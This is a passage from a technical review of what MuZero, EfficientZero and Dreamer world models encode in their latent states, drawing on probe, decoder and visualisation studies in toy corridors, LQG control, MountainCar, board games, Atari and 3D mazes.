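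The policy target separates the two positions because the best move is right from +1 and left from −1. The reward loss separates them after two unrolled steps to the right, which earn rewards of 0 and then 1 from +1 but only zeros from −1. The dynamics function gives one output for each latent and action, so it can't predict both outcomes from a merged latent. The value loss on unrolled states separates them after just one step to the right, when the value is 1 if the start was +1 and 0.81 if it was −1.

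But the reward and value terms help only if the recordings contain the same moves from both positions. An agent that always walks to the nearest end never steps right from −1. Its recordings show two steps left from −1 and two steps right from +1, both with rewards of 0 and 1, and a merged latent fits them perfectly. Only the policy target then separates the positions.

He and colleagues found a related weakness in trained agents. They trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander (a simulated landing task), and 20 on Breakout, and compared the model's predicted sum of rewards with the true sum for every possible action sequence of four or eight steps. The errors were larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. Even for the agent's own policy, the errors grew with the number of unrolled steps. He and colleagues did not test the latent states for any true variable,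 and the errors could come from the reward prediction instead. Still, a researcher who unrolls only the actions the agent is likely to choose may well overestimate how much information about the true variables the latent states retain.

The corridor also shows how little a guarantee for one policy constrains the dynamics. Suppose the dynamics function moves the agent from −1 to +2 when it steps left, instead of to −2. Both positions have a value of 1, so best play from −1 is still worth 0.9, and the model is properly value equivalent for that policy. It is not value equivalent for a policy that always steps left, which is worth 0.9 from −1 in the real corridor but in the model circles through +2, +1, 0 and −1 forever and gets no reward. A transferred probe on the unrolled latent would give +2 when the real agent is at −2. MuZero's policy loss would penalise this error, because the best moves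 at −2 and +2 differ.

### Which variables the full loss protects

If the recorded moves are varied enough, every pair of positions in the corridor differs in some target, so the latent state must encode the position to minimize the full loss. More generally, it must distinguish two situations if the difference between them changes the policy, the value or a reward, either immediately or within the five unrolled steps. Later effects still count through the value, which estimates all future reward. But if moving the ball in Pong by one pixel changes neither the best move nor the likely winner of the point, ignoring the difference barely increases MuZero's loss.

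Suppose the corridor is now painted red in half of the episodes and blue in the other half. All the targets are the same for both colours, so the encoder can drop the colour without raising the loss. Only the small penalty on weights and the limited size of the network discourage keeping it, so a probe might well find the colour in a trained agent's latent state. That would show that the encoder kept the colour, which an untrained network might also do.

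*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes that the same probe cannot be used to judge both a latent built for forecasting and a latent built for control, because they keep different information. If a probe fails to recover colour from MuZero's latent state, that is not evidence that MuZero plays badly, though it would count against a model meant to predict images. The paper groups EfficientZero with MuZero as a model that learns its dynamics from reward and policy alone, which overlooks EfficientZero's consistency loss.

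The loss also does not determine how the latent state encodes the information. In the corridor, a latent state containing only the value and the probability of stepping right would satisfy the entire loss, because these two numbers together determine the position. If the agent visits the five inner positions equally often, the best linear probe on these numbers predicts −1.5 for both positions on the left, 0 for the middle and 1.5 for both on the right. This gives an R² of 0.9, whereas a nonlinear probe would reach 1.

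MuZero's loss constrains the unrolled latent even less when the environment is random. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that, under some continuity assumptions, a deterministic dynamics function can still give the correct expected value one step ahead. If a step could lead to either of two positions, the unrolled latent only needs to have the average of their values, and it may not correspond to any position the agent could be in. A consistency loss based on squared distance instead pulls the unrolled latent towards the average of the possible encoded latents. That average latent is guaranteed to have the average value only if the value is a linear function of the latent state, plus a constant.

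### When predicting costs is enough

Control theory offers a more favourable result, for a problem simple enough to analyse completely. In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, a hidden state $x_t$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t$$

where $u_t$ is the action, $y_t$ is the observation, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are Gaussian noise. The cost at each step is $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, and the goal is to keep its average low. If the matrices are known, a standard method called the Kalman filter computes the best estimate of the hidden state from past observations and actions, and the best action is a linear function of that estimate.

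In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and Tedrake (2022) proved that, for tasks of fixed length, an agent that doesn't know the matrices can learn such a state by predicting costs alone, without reconstructing observations. In Part II, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to tasks that run indefinitely and to a method modelled on MuZero, which they had first presented in *Toward Understanding State Representation Learning in MuZero* (2023).

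Their agent first applies random Gaussian actions and records the costs. It then predicts the sum of the next few costs from its recent history $h_t$ of observations and actions, after subtracting the known cost of the actions:

$$\bar c_t \approx \lVert M h_t \rVert^2 + b$$

Ordinary regression gives the matrix $N = M^\top M$, and factoring $N$ gives the encoder $M$, so the latent state is $M h_t$. The agent then learns the latent dynamics, either by predicting the next latent state or, in the MuZero style, by predicting the next sum of costs. The excess cost of the learned controller shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the recording. With enough data, the learned state comes close to the Kalman filter's estimate, up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. A linear probe can undo that change, so it could recover nearly all of the filter's estimate of the hidden state.

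This result is consistent with the corridor because the encoder here is linear. A quadratic cost is the same for $x$ and $-x$, just as the value in the corridor is the same for +1 and −1, so a neural network could output $|x|$, which predicts the cost $x^2$ perfectly but loses the sign. A linear encoder that gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output must output zero for both, and then it can't predict the cost. The restriction to linear encoders therefore separates $x$ from $-x$, much as the policy target separates +1 from −1 in the corridor.

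The proof makes many assumptions. The system must be linear, with Gaussian noise, and stable, so that it settles down when left alone. The actions must be able to influence every direction of the hidden state, and the observations must reveal every direction over time. Every direction must also affect the costs within a limited number of steps, which rules out features that never affect them, such as the colour of the corridor.

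Atari games violate nearly all of the LQG result's assumptions. Pixels are not a linear function of the ball's position, and a bouncing ball does not follow linear dynamics. Points are rare and come in whole numbers, so they do not behave like a quadratic cost. The recordings come from an agent that increasingly repeats its own good moves, not from random Gaussian actions. Much of the screen also never affects the score, so the condition on the costs would fail for those pixels even if the game were linear. The LQG result is good evidence that rewards can carry enough information to recover a full state, but it does not show that MuZero recovers one in Pong.

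Tian and colleagues also noticed that the encoder and the dynamics function can end up using different coordinates, because costs do not change when the latent state is rotated or reflected. This affects probes on unrolled latents. Suppose the hidden state is one number $x$, an action $u$ changes it to $x + u$, and the cost is $x^2$. The encoder outputs $x$, but the dynamics function outputs $-(x+u)$. Starting from 1 with two actions of +1, the true states are 2 and 3, with costs of 4 and 9. The model's first step gives −2, whose cost is also 4, so the one-step loss is zero. Its second step gives 1, whose cost is 1 instead of 9. After the first step, a probe transferred from the encoder's outputs would read −2 instead of 2, while a probe refitted to the unrolled latents would learn a negative weight.

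The model's second step gives $-(-2+1) = 1$, with a cost of 1 instead of 9. Predicting several steps therefore reveals this error, which Tian and colleagues note as an advantage of MuZero. Their own method predicts one step and needs an extra regression to align the coordinates. However, a neural network could keep encoded states in one region of the latent space and unrolled states in another, and predict correctly from both. The predicted costs would then be correct however many steps the model was unrolled.

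### The MountainCar study

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) were the first to examine MuZero's latent states directly, in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. They trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. The true state consists of the car's position and velocity. The encoder receives these two numbers directly instead of images, so it does not have to discover them, and the study shows what it does with them.

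The latent state in the main plots has four numbers. MuZero rescales every latent so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1, which leaves only two of the four free to vary at any moment. De Vries and colleagues encoded the whole range of positions and velocities, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot the latents in three dimensions. Early in training all the states fell in nearly the same place, and they spread out as the agent learned. In the trained agent, the flat grid of positions and velocities had become a curved sheet, with some parts stretched and others compressed. De Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero recovers the true state space to a large extent without being trained to do so.

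In the true state space, states with low and high values often lie side by side, because a small difference in speed can decide whether the car reaches the top on this swing or has to roll back for another. Colouring the same points by value showed these neighbours far apart in the latent space, with low values on one side and high values on the other. De Vries and colleagues interpret this as grouping states by how quickly the car can get from one to another. But they note that MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states that are close in this sense also have similar values. The plots therefore can't show whether the latent space groups states by travel time or by value, and one would expect the loss to produce grouping by value alone.

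De Vries and colleagues visualised the latent states but fitted no probe, so there is no R² for position or velocity. If the sheet does not fold onto itself, a nonlinear probe should recover both variables, but a linear probe would lose accuracy wherever the sheet curves. Both probes would be less accurate where the sheet is compressed. Visualisation also depends on a tiny latent state, and for Go and Atari the main evidence comes from decoded pictures.

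De Vries and colleagues compared encoded and unrolled latents by plotting one successful drive up the hill twice. For one path they encoded the true state at every step. For the other they encoded only the first state and then applied the dynamics function with the same actions. The two paths should describe the same drive, but they separated, and the unrolled path ran through a completely different region of the latent space. The researchers saw this repeatedly across experiments. A probe trained on encoded latents would have no training data in that region and would probably do badly there. A probe refitted on unrolled latents might still recover the car's position, but the plot doesn't show whether it would.

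A behavioural test suggests that the unrolled latents did keep something useful. De Vries and colleagues showed the agents the true state only once every so many steps, so the agents had to act on unrolled latents in between. All the agents still solved the task with ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. Standard MuZero did this despite the separation of its two paths. However, the test covers only one run of each agent and does not require an accurate position. Pushing in the direction of travel is enough to get out of the valley, so an agent could succeed by tracking little more than which way the car is moving.

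### What two added losses change

De Vries and colleagues then tried to bring the two paths together with two extra training terms. The first, contrastive regularisation, is similar to EfficientZero's later consistency loss. It penalises the squared distance between the unrolled latent and the encoded latent for the same time step, and mainly adjusts the dynamics function. Unlike EfficientZero's loss, it compares the latent states themselves, so they would be numerically equal if the loss were zero. The second term trains a decoder to reconstruct the true observation from the unrolled latent. In MountainCar that observation is the position and velocity, so this term directly trains the latent state to contain the variables that a probe would be trained to predict.

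In the plots, both terms kept the encoded and unrolled paths closer together, and the contrastive term made them almost coincide. Both terms also sped up learning on MountainCar, especially the contrastive one, though all versions reached the same final performance. With the contrastive term and a four-number latent, the blindfolded agent still solved the task with up to 200 steps between observations. That is the maximum length of an episode, so the agent could reach the goal after seeing only the starting state. On CartPole, where rewards arrive at every step, neither term clearly helped. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the terms help most when rewards are rare and the ordinary loss gives the latent state little structure early on.

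Popovici's bachelor's thesis, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (2025), tested similar loss terms on Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pacman with about two hours of game time. A consistency loss improved the scores in some games, while reconstructing the pixels did not help and sometimes hurt. Both results depended heavily on the weight given to the extra term. In Atari the decoder has to reproduce a whole screen, whereas in MountainCar it reproduces only two numbers, both of which matter to the task. Popovici compared only game scores, so the thesis does not show whether either term made the ball or the ghosts easier to find in the latent state.

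## Board squares and moving objects in MuZero's decoded states

MuZero's latent state for an Atari game has thousands of numbers, too many to plot the way de Vries and colleagues plotted their MountainCar agent's four-number state. Guei and colleagues instead used a decoder to turn latent states from before and after unrolling back into boards and screens, which they compared with the real game.

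### Five agents with decoders

Guei and colleagues trained five MuZero agents, one each for Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (a game on a 15 by 15 board in which the first player to line up five stones wins), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added two terms to MuZero's own loss $L_\mu$:

$$L = L_\mu + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} l^d\big(o_{t+k}, \hat o^{(k)}_{t+k}\big) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{5} l^c\big(s_{t+k}, s^{(k)}_{t+k}\big)$$

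The first new term compares the decoder's output $\hat o$ with the true observation $o$, and the second is a consistency loss like EfficientZero's. The decoder term covers the encoded latent and all five unrolled latents, so the decoder learns to decode both kinds. Training on this term also adjusts the encoder and the dynamics function.

| Setting | Go and Gomoku | Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong |
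|---|---|---|
| Decoder weight $\lambda_d$ | 1 | 25 |
| Consistency weight $\lambda_c$ | 0 | 1 |
| Unrolled steps in training | 5 | 5 |
| Input | Stones and the player to move; for Go, the stones of the last eight turns | The last eight colour frames, at 96 by 96 pixels, with the actions |
| Decoder's output | The whole input | The current frame only |

To see whether the decoder affected play, Guei and colleagues trained a second agent for each game with $\lambda_d = 0$ and all other settings unchanged. The Atari agents trained this way still had the consistency loss, so they are not quite the original MuZero.

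| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Elo rating from 200 games |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Elo rating from 200 games |
| Breakout | 358.9 | 383.2 | Average return |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 | Average return |
| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 | Average return |

An 89-point Elo advantage means winning about 62% of games. But when Guei and colleagues varied the two weights in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, so the advantage may come from chance variation between training runs. In Breakout, the returns ranged from 331 to 384, again without a trend. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder does not significantly affect playing strength.

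However, agents that perform equally well can have different latent states. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an earlier test of MuZero with a reconstruction loss in five environments, including the puzzle game Sokoban and a simulated humanoid. The agents' performance stayed about the same, but the model became more accurate. A decoder trained along with the agent can therefore improve the latent states it is supposed to measure.

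### What the pictures contain

Guei and colleagues first decoded encoded latents, without unrolling. In Go, the decoded stones matched the real board. In Gomoku, some faint stones appeared on empty points, which Guei and colleagues think is probably due to the larger board. In the Atari games, most objects had the right outlines, but Breakout's ball was missing, Ms. Pacman's ghosts were blurred and Pong's ball was faint.

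These pictures came from the agents' most recent games. The pictures were worse for states from the same agents' earliest games, when they played badly and reached situations they rarely reached later. Blurry stones appeared in the wrong places on the boards, and Breakout's bricks and Pong's ball were blurred or missing. A variable that a decoder or probe recovers from skilled play may therefore be much harder to recover from states that skilled play rarely reaches.

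They then unrolled the model for 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps with the real actions and decoded the results:

| Game | Encoded latent | As unrolling gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Stones accurate | Clear for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Gomoku | Mostly accurate, with some false stones | Clear for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Score, paddle and bricks can blur |
| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Score, Pacman and ghosts can blur |
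| Pong | Ball faint | Score and ball can blur |

Guei and colleagues attribute the difference between board games and Atari mainly to visual complexity. Another explanation is that the actions specify far more of the future state in a board game. After five moves in Gomoku, the board has the old stones plus five new ones at the points given by the actions. The dynamics function receives both players' moves, so it only has to keep the old stones and add the new ones. Go is harder because some moves capture stones, but the moves still completely determine the resulting board.

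In Pong, the actions specify only the agent's own paddle movements, so the dynamics function must also predict the movements of the ball and the opponent's paddle. Predicting a Go board mostly means copying the existing stones and adding new ones. Predicting Pong would require more than that even if its screen were equally simple.

The shape of the latent state may matter too. In MuZero's usual design, each point of a Go board has its own cell in the latent grid. Each cell of the 6 by 6 Atari grid covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so the cell's values have to encode where a ball is within the patch. The five agents also differ in their inputs and loss weights, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of visual complexity. The consistency loss is unlikely to explain why the board games held up better, because the Atari agents had it and the board-game agents didn't.

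### Errors over whole games

To measure the decline, Guei and colleagues took 500 recent and 500 early games for each agent. For every time step $t$, they unrolled the model to $t$ from five steps earlier and from the start of the game. They compared the decoded picture with the true observation. They also compared the unrolled latent, policy and value with those the model gives when it encodes the true observation at $t$. For Atari, they compared predicted and real rewards as well.

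The errors generally grew with unrolling, though less in the board games than in Atari, and were larger in the early games than in the recent ones. In Pong, the value and reward errors spiked regularly because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong moments. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that it is hard to predict exactly when a point will be lost.

In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps. Guei and colleagues suggest that the model may keep its errors from growing indefinitely. A less favourable possibility is that the latent state no longer contains anything specific to the moment. A decoder that always produced the average screen would also have a roughly stable error, and adding that error to the plots would help to tell the two cases apart. The picture errors are also hard to compare between games, because Go's decoder outputs 18 grids of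 zeros and ones while Breakout's outputs a colour image.

Guei and colleagues also used principal component analysis to draw each game as two paths, one from the true observations and one from the decoded ones. In the board games, the two paths stayed close even when the model had unrolled from the first move. In Atari, the decoded path stayed close to the true one when the model unrolled for five steps, but not when it unrolled from the start of the game. They suggest this is because training unrolls the model for only five steps.

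The plots are weak evidence about small objects because principal components capture whatever changes most across the image, which in Breakout is probably the wall of bricks. The five-step path for Breakout stayed close to the true path even though the decoder could not show the ball.

### Accurate values from blurry boards

The search applies the dynamics function to many actions that nobody plays, including some that are impossible. Guei and colleagues decoded the states in one of the Gomoku agent's search trees. The decoded boards were clear for states that could occur in a real game, but became blurry when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won.

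The predicted values were more robust than the decoded images. Guei and colleagues took 500 recent Gomoku games, unrolled the model for 100 steps past the end of each game, and compared its predicted value with the actual result. The values remained accurate for about ten steps, so the latent states still encoded the winner at depths where, judging by the search tree, the decoded board was probably blurry. We would expect this from value equivalence.

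Errors in individual values may also partly cancel in the search, which averages over many states. In Go, unrolled and encoded values were much closer when averaged over 15 or 30 successive states than when compared individually. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference because the unrolled values were consistently too high or too low.

Guei and colleagues argue that the search can still find the best action if the errors average out to zero. The errors in Pong don't, although a constant error would do no harm if it were the same for every action. Giving the search more simulations (steps that each add a state to the tree) improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search used thousands of simulations, possibly because errors built up in deeply unrolled states.

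### What a missing ball proves

The ball is missing from Breakout's decoded states, but the encoder very likely still captures something about it. MuZero's search starts from the encoded latent state and gets no other information about the screen. Guei and colleagues' agent averaged 359 points, while Ye and colleagues list 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. An agent can hardly score that well without information about where to put the paddle. The latent state may encode where the ball will come down rather than its current coordinates.

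The ball could still be missing from the picture because leaving it out adds little to the decoder's loss. Suppose the ball is a white square of 2 by 2 pixels on a black screen of 96 by 96, with white as 1 and black as 0. A decoder that leaves the ball out gets 4 of 9,216 pixels wrong, for a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A brightness error of 2% in every pixel would give about the same error.

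Suppose the ball can be in any of 48 by 48 places, and the latent state narrows this down to a block of 4 by 4. The picture with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the 16 possible pictures, so each place in the block gets one sixteenth of full brightness. This smear is almost invisible, and it lowers the error by only 6% compared with leaving the ball out. Yet a probe that returned the centre of the block would be at most 3 pixels off in either direction, and its R² would be 0.99 for both coordinates.

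The two methods differ because a probe for the ball's height is scored only on how well it predicts that height, regardless of how many pixels the ball covers.

Guei and colleagues' tests with different weights show how much the decoded screens depend on training choices. In Breakout, the screens were mostly wrong with a decoder weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The consistency loss also made them markedly clearer. Returns did not follow this pattern, and the highest, 384, came from the agent with the lowest decoder weight. A higher weight could have improved the decoder itself or pushed the encoder to store more of the screen. These effects can't be separated when the encoder and decoder are trained together.

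In Go, the boards decoded at low decoder weights had a few misplaced stones, all in a ko, where the players could recapture single stones forever if the rules didn't forbid it. The rest of the board was clear at every weight. This makes it more plausible that an ordinary MuZero agent for Go, which has a decoder weight of 0, also encodes most of the stones, but the lowest weight tested was 0.1.

The same pixel problem can affect Dreamer's own decoder. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of five trained agents and let a separately trained Pong player act in the frames they generated. In DreamerV3's frames, the ball sometimes disappeared. A new policy that learned entirely inside the frozen DreamerV3 model averaged −20.9 points in the real game, where the minimum is −21, compared with −5.5 for the original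 agent. When they trained the model with an extra loss on the ball's pixels, averaged over the ball's area instead of the whole screen, the ball stayed visible and bounced off the paddle. In a separate test with policies that learned from generated images, the extra loss raised the average score from −19.2 to −13.4. These results support the idea that an ordinary pixel loss gives the ball too little weight. However, Lu and colleagues judged the frames by eye, trained each original agent only once, and did not probe the latent states for the ball's position.

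### Decoders that leave the agent unchanged

A decoder can't change the agent's latent state if its training signal isn't passed back to the agent. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, used such a decoder on MuZero in Chaser and Climber, two Atari-like games with computer-generated levels. They compared an ordinary MuZero agent, whose decoder could not influence it, with one trained with a reconstruction loss.

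In Chaser, the ordinary agent's latent state contained the character's precise position only at the current step. The picture decoded five unrolled steps later no longer showed it precisely. With the reconstruction loss, the model could predict the position over several steps. Anand and colleagues found this somewhat surprising given value equivalence, since a player surely needs to know where its own character is. They suggest that rewards alone may not be enough to learn even the relevant dynamics in such varied games.

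This is the closest published test of how an ordinary MuZero's decoded states change with unrolling, and it suggests that Guei and colleagues' Atari pictures may make the original agent look better than it is. But it compares only a few frames by eye, and the two decoders had different losses. Anand and colleagues added the largest single pixel error to the reconstruction loss because a decoder can do well on average by modelling only the easy parts of the screen. The ordinary agent's decoder minimised only the mean squared error, so it may have missed details that the latent state contained.

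Ye and colleagues also froze the agent before decoding its states. They trained one version of EfficientZero with the consistency loss and one without, then fitted a decoder to each. Each decoder had the encoder's layers in reverse order. The decoders reconstructed the current screen well from both versions' states. After one to five unrolled steps, they still produced recognisable screens from the version trained with the consistency loss, but could not reconstruct the screen from the other version's states.

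This could mean that the dynamics function lost the information without the consistency loss, or that the information was still there in a form the decoder could not read. From Ye and colleagues' description, the decoder seems to have learned only from encoded latents, in which case it works like a transferred probe. They describe the problem as a shift between the encoder's states and the dynamics function's, and de Vries and colleagues saw such a shift in MountainCar. Refitting the decoder to the unrolled latents would show whether the screen was still recoverable.

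The version without the consistency loss also played much worse. Its median score over 26 Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human, was 0.34, compared with 1.09 for the version with the loss. In Pong, it averaged −1.5 points, compared with 20.1. The loss helped the agent learn from two hours of play, but the scores don't show how much of the benefit came from better unrolled states.

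Guei and colleagues note that their unrolled pictures are much clearer than EfficientZero's and suggest that their higher decoder weight may be the reason. That weight affected their agent, whereas Ye and colleagues' agent was frozen, so no decoder weight could have changed it. Guei and colleagues also trained their decoder on unrolled latents. Their clearer pictures are therefore not evidence that an ordinary MuZero or EfficientZero agent predicts the screen equally well.

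### The missing probe study

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fit linear probes to an ordinary MuZero or EfficientZero agent on Atari using labels from the game's memory. Zhang's probes for Atari objects cover IRIS and DIAMOND, which work quite differently. So there is no published R² for the ball's position in MuZero's latent state, before or after unrolling.

One study, *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), applies linear probes to a standard MuZero agent trained on the card game Skyjo. Each player has a grid of 12 cards, most of them face down at first, and tries to end with the lowest total. The study compares this agent with a version that also learns to predict the winner and each player's final rank, and receives information about whose perspective to take. The probes were ridge regressions on 44,179 decisions from 150 games.

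For the standard agent, the probe reached an R² of 0.75 for the number of face-down cards and 0.48 for the sum of the visible cards. The encoder receives the visible cards as input, so the agent either discarded part of this information or encoded it nonlinearly. Haile did not report probes on the raw input or on an untrained network, so it is hard to tell how much the agent's training contributed.

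For the sum of the player's own face-down cards, the standard agent's R² was not positive, while the modified agent's reached 0.08. Haile concludes that the standard agent discards all linear traces of the hidden cards. This is doubtful given the probe's result for the number of face-down cards. A Skyjo card is worth about 5 points on average, so multiplying the predicted number by 5 should already predict the sum better than always guessing the average sum. If both figures refer to the same player's cards, the probe for the sum probably overfitted. Haile tested only encoded latents, so the study provides no evidence about the dynamics function in Skyjo.

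An Atari study could begin with the trained agents and decoders that Guei and colleagues have released. Breakout would be the most informative first game. If a linear probe found the ball in latent states whose decoded pictures show no ball, the decoder would be at fault. If even a strong nonlinear probe failed to find it, the agent would probably be encoding something else, such as where the paddle should go.

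Those agents learned with a decoder, so the researcher would also need to train an ordinary MuZero with both extra weights set to 0. Running the same probes on both agents would show how much the decoder had changed the latent state. Probing on recordings of random and expert play, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did, would show whether the ball is still recoverable in situations the agent rarely reaches.

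Probing the ordinary agent after 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps would then test the dynamics function. If the ball has faded in a decoded picture, the model may have moved it to the wrong place, encoded it differently or lost it. Transferred, refitted and reference probes could help tell these cases apart. They would also give the error in pixels, which could be compared with the height of Pong's paddle to see whether it is large enough to make the agent miss.

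## Maze layouts, object locations and inventories in Dreamer's recurrent state

Dreamer has a published probe benchmark with labels from the simulator, which MuZero still lacks. The benchmark tests harder variables than the position of the ball in Pong. The ball is on the screen at almost every step, so an encoder can find it from the current image. An agent inside a maze cannot see most of the walls, so its latent state can contain them only if the network has stored them from earlier images.

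Dreamer has to carry information from earlier frames in its recurrent state $h_t$, because $z_t$ depends only on $h_t$ and the current image. If a probe recovers a wall that can't be seen in the current image or reliably guessed, the information was in $h_t$, even if the probe read it from $z_t$. Velocity also requires earlier frames, but a few recent ones are enough to compute it, while a maze layout can take hundreds.

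### The Memory Maze benchmark

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, built simulated mazes with a new random layout for every episode. The agent receives first-person 64-by-64-pixel images. A coloured border shows which object to find next, and touching that object earns one point and changes the target. Walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, so an agent that has stored their locations can take the shortest route to each new target. The smallest maze has 9 by 9 cells, three objects and episodes of 1,000 steps. The largest has 15 by 15 cells, six objects and episodes of 4,000 steps, and there are two sizes in between.

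Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each at two maze sizes, the smallest and the largest. They trained the probes on 29,000 episodes of each size and tested them on the other 1,000. A scripted planner walked to random points with some noise in its actions, so the recordings cover the mazes well and don't reflect any trained agent's habits. Each episode has its own maze, so a probe can't do well on the test episodes by memorising the training mazes.

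Each world model learned from the recorded images and actions. A probe with four hidden layers of 1,024 units then learned to make predictions from the model's frozen latent state and the agent's true position and direction. Its first target was whether each cell of the maze was a wall, and its second was where each object was relative to the agent. Scoring used only the second half of each test episode, because early on the agent had not seen enough of the maze.

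The main model was DreamerV2's world model, the version before DreamerV3, with 2,048 numbers in $h_t$ and 1,024 in $z_t$. The probe took both as input. Pasukonis and colleagues trained this model both normally and with truncated backpropagation through time, which changes the starting point of the recurrent state in training.

Dreamer trains on stretches of 48 steps, and $h$ normally starts each stretch at zero. Storing information about a wall in $h$ for more than 48 steps never lowers the loss, because no prediction in training depends on it. With truncated backpropagation, the model processes each episode in order and starts each stretch from the final state of the previous one. Gradients still stop at the boundary between stretches, so the network gets no direct correction for failing to store something 200 steps earlier. But older contents of $h$ can now improve its predictions, so training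 can favor preserving them. During testing, both versions carry $h$ through all 1,000 steps.

The comparison also included a simpler recurrent model that takes the output of a separately trained image encoder as input, and the same encoder alone, which has no memory. The supervised reference had the simpler model's architecture but was trained directly on the probe's labels. It gives an estimate of what a recurrent network of this kind can store when it is trained to predict exactly these variables.

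| Model | Walls, 9×9 | Walls, 15×15 | Object error, 9×9 | Object error, 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 80.8% | 78.3% | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| Dreamer's world model | 89.0% | 80.0% | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Simpler recurrent model, truncated backpropagation | 90.0% | 80.2% | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Dreamer's world model, truncated backpropagation | 94.0% | 80.5% | 2.5 | 5.8 |
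| Supervised reference | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The object errors are root-mean-square errors in grid cells, as in the 2023 conference version by Pasukonis and colleagues. The first version reported mean squared errors.

The constant guess scores high on walls because most cells are the same in nearly every maze. Of the 81 cells in the small maze, the constant guess gets about 16 wrong, the current image 13, Dreamer's ordinary world model 9 and the version with truncated backpropagation 5. Of the 225 cells in the large maze, the constant guess gets 49 wrong and the best Dreamer model 44. Dreamer's recurrent state therefore held most of what varies in the layout of small mazes but very little of what varies in large ones. Even the supervised reference gets 26 cells wrong in the large maze, so Dreamer's loss can't fully explain the errors there. The recurrent network may be too limited,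 or the planner may not have explored enough of the maze.

Object locations seem easier to recover. The best Dreamer model explains about 74% of their variance in the small maze and 48% in the large one, relative to the constant guess. However, the 48% may reflect little information about the objects. The labels are positions relative to the agent, so a probe that had only the agent's position and direction could place every object at the centre of the maze. If the agent and the objects are spread equally widely, that prediction explains half the variance.

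The image-only model explains just 13% in the large maze, so its probe evidently did not make this guess, although the benchmark's general description lists the agent's position and direction among the probe's inputs. Dreamer's state could also have supplied the position, since the network can track the agent's movements. A control probe given only the position and direction would show how much of the 48% concerns the objects.

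### Why a linear probe failed

Pasukonis and colleagues first tried a linear probe for the walls of the small maze, and it did poorly. Accuracy rose as they added layers, up to four, and hardly changed after that. The linear probe failed partly because the labels place the walls on a fixed map. If the latent state records a wall two cells ahead of the agent, the wall's position on that map depends on where the agent stands and which way it faces, and a linear probe can't change the weight on one input according to the value of another. The probe would therefore fail even if a map centred on the agent were perfectly linear in $h_t$. Labels that give the walls relative to the agent would have been a fairer test of linearity.

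A four-layer probe raises the opposite worry, that it may compute the layout itself. When Pasukonis and colleagues trained the same probe on an untrained world model, it scored only marginally above the constant guess, so training the world model mattered. But this control does not show that the trained state contains a map. The state could contain a record of recent turns and views, from which the probe assembles the layout.

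### Probed models and scored agents

The world models in the benchmark learned from recordings of the planner and never played for reward. Pasukonis and colleagues also trained separate agents to play, for 100 million steps each, but measured only their reward and did not probe their memory. These agents were DreamerV2, with and without truncated backpropagation, and the model-free agent IMPALA.

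| Player | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths with the full map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, truncated backpropagation | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, with an object-location loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

The rewards are consistent with the probe scores. Dreamer with truncated backpropagation got close to the maximum reward in the small maze, where a probe could recover 94% of the cells, and very little reward in the largest. The human scores come from one player, who played ten episodes in each maze.

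In the last row, the error in predicting object locations also trains the world model, so the predictor no longer works as a probe. The added training signal raised the score in the 11 by 11 maze from 31.4 to 44.5, about the human level. Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that memory had limited the agent's score. That is likely, but the extra loss also trains the encoder to locate objects in view, so some of the gain may come from better perception.

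These results date from 2022, and later agents have moved past them. Deng, Park and Ahn (2023), in *Facing Off World Model Backbones*, repeated the probes with an implementation based on DreamerV3 and got slightly better scores for the version with truncated backpropagation. They also tested a world model built from state-space layers, which update a running state $x$ by a linear rule and compute an output $y$ from it:

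$$x_n = A x_{n-1} + B u_n, \qquad y_n = C x_n + D u_n$$

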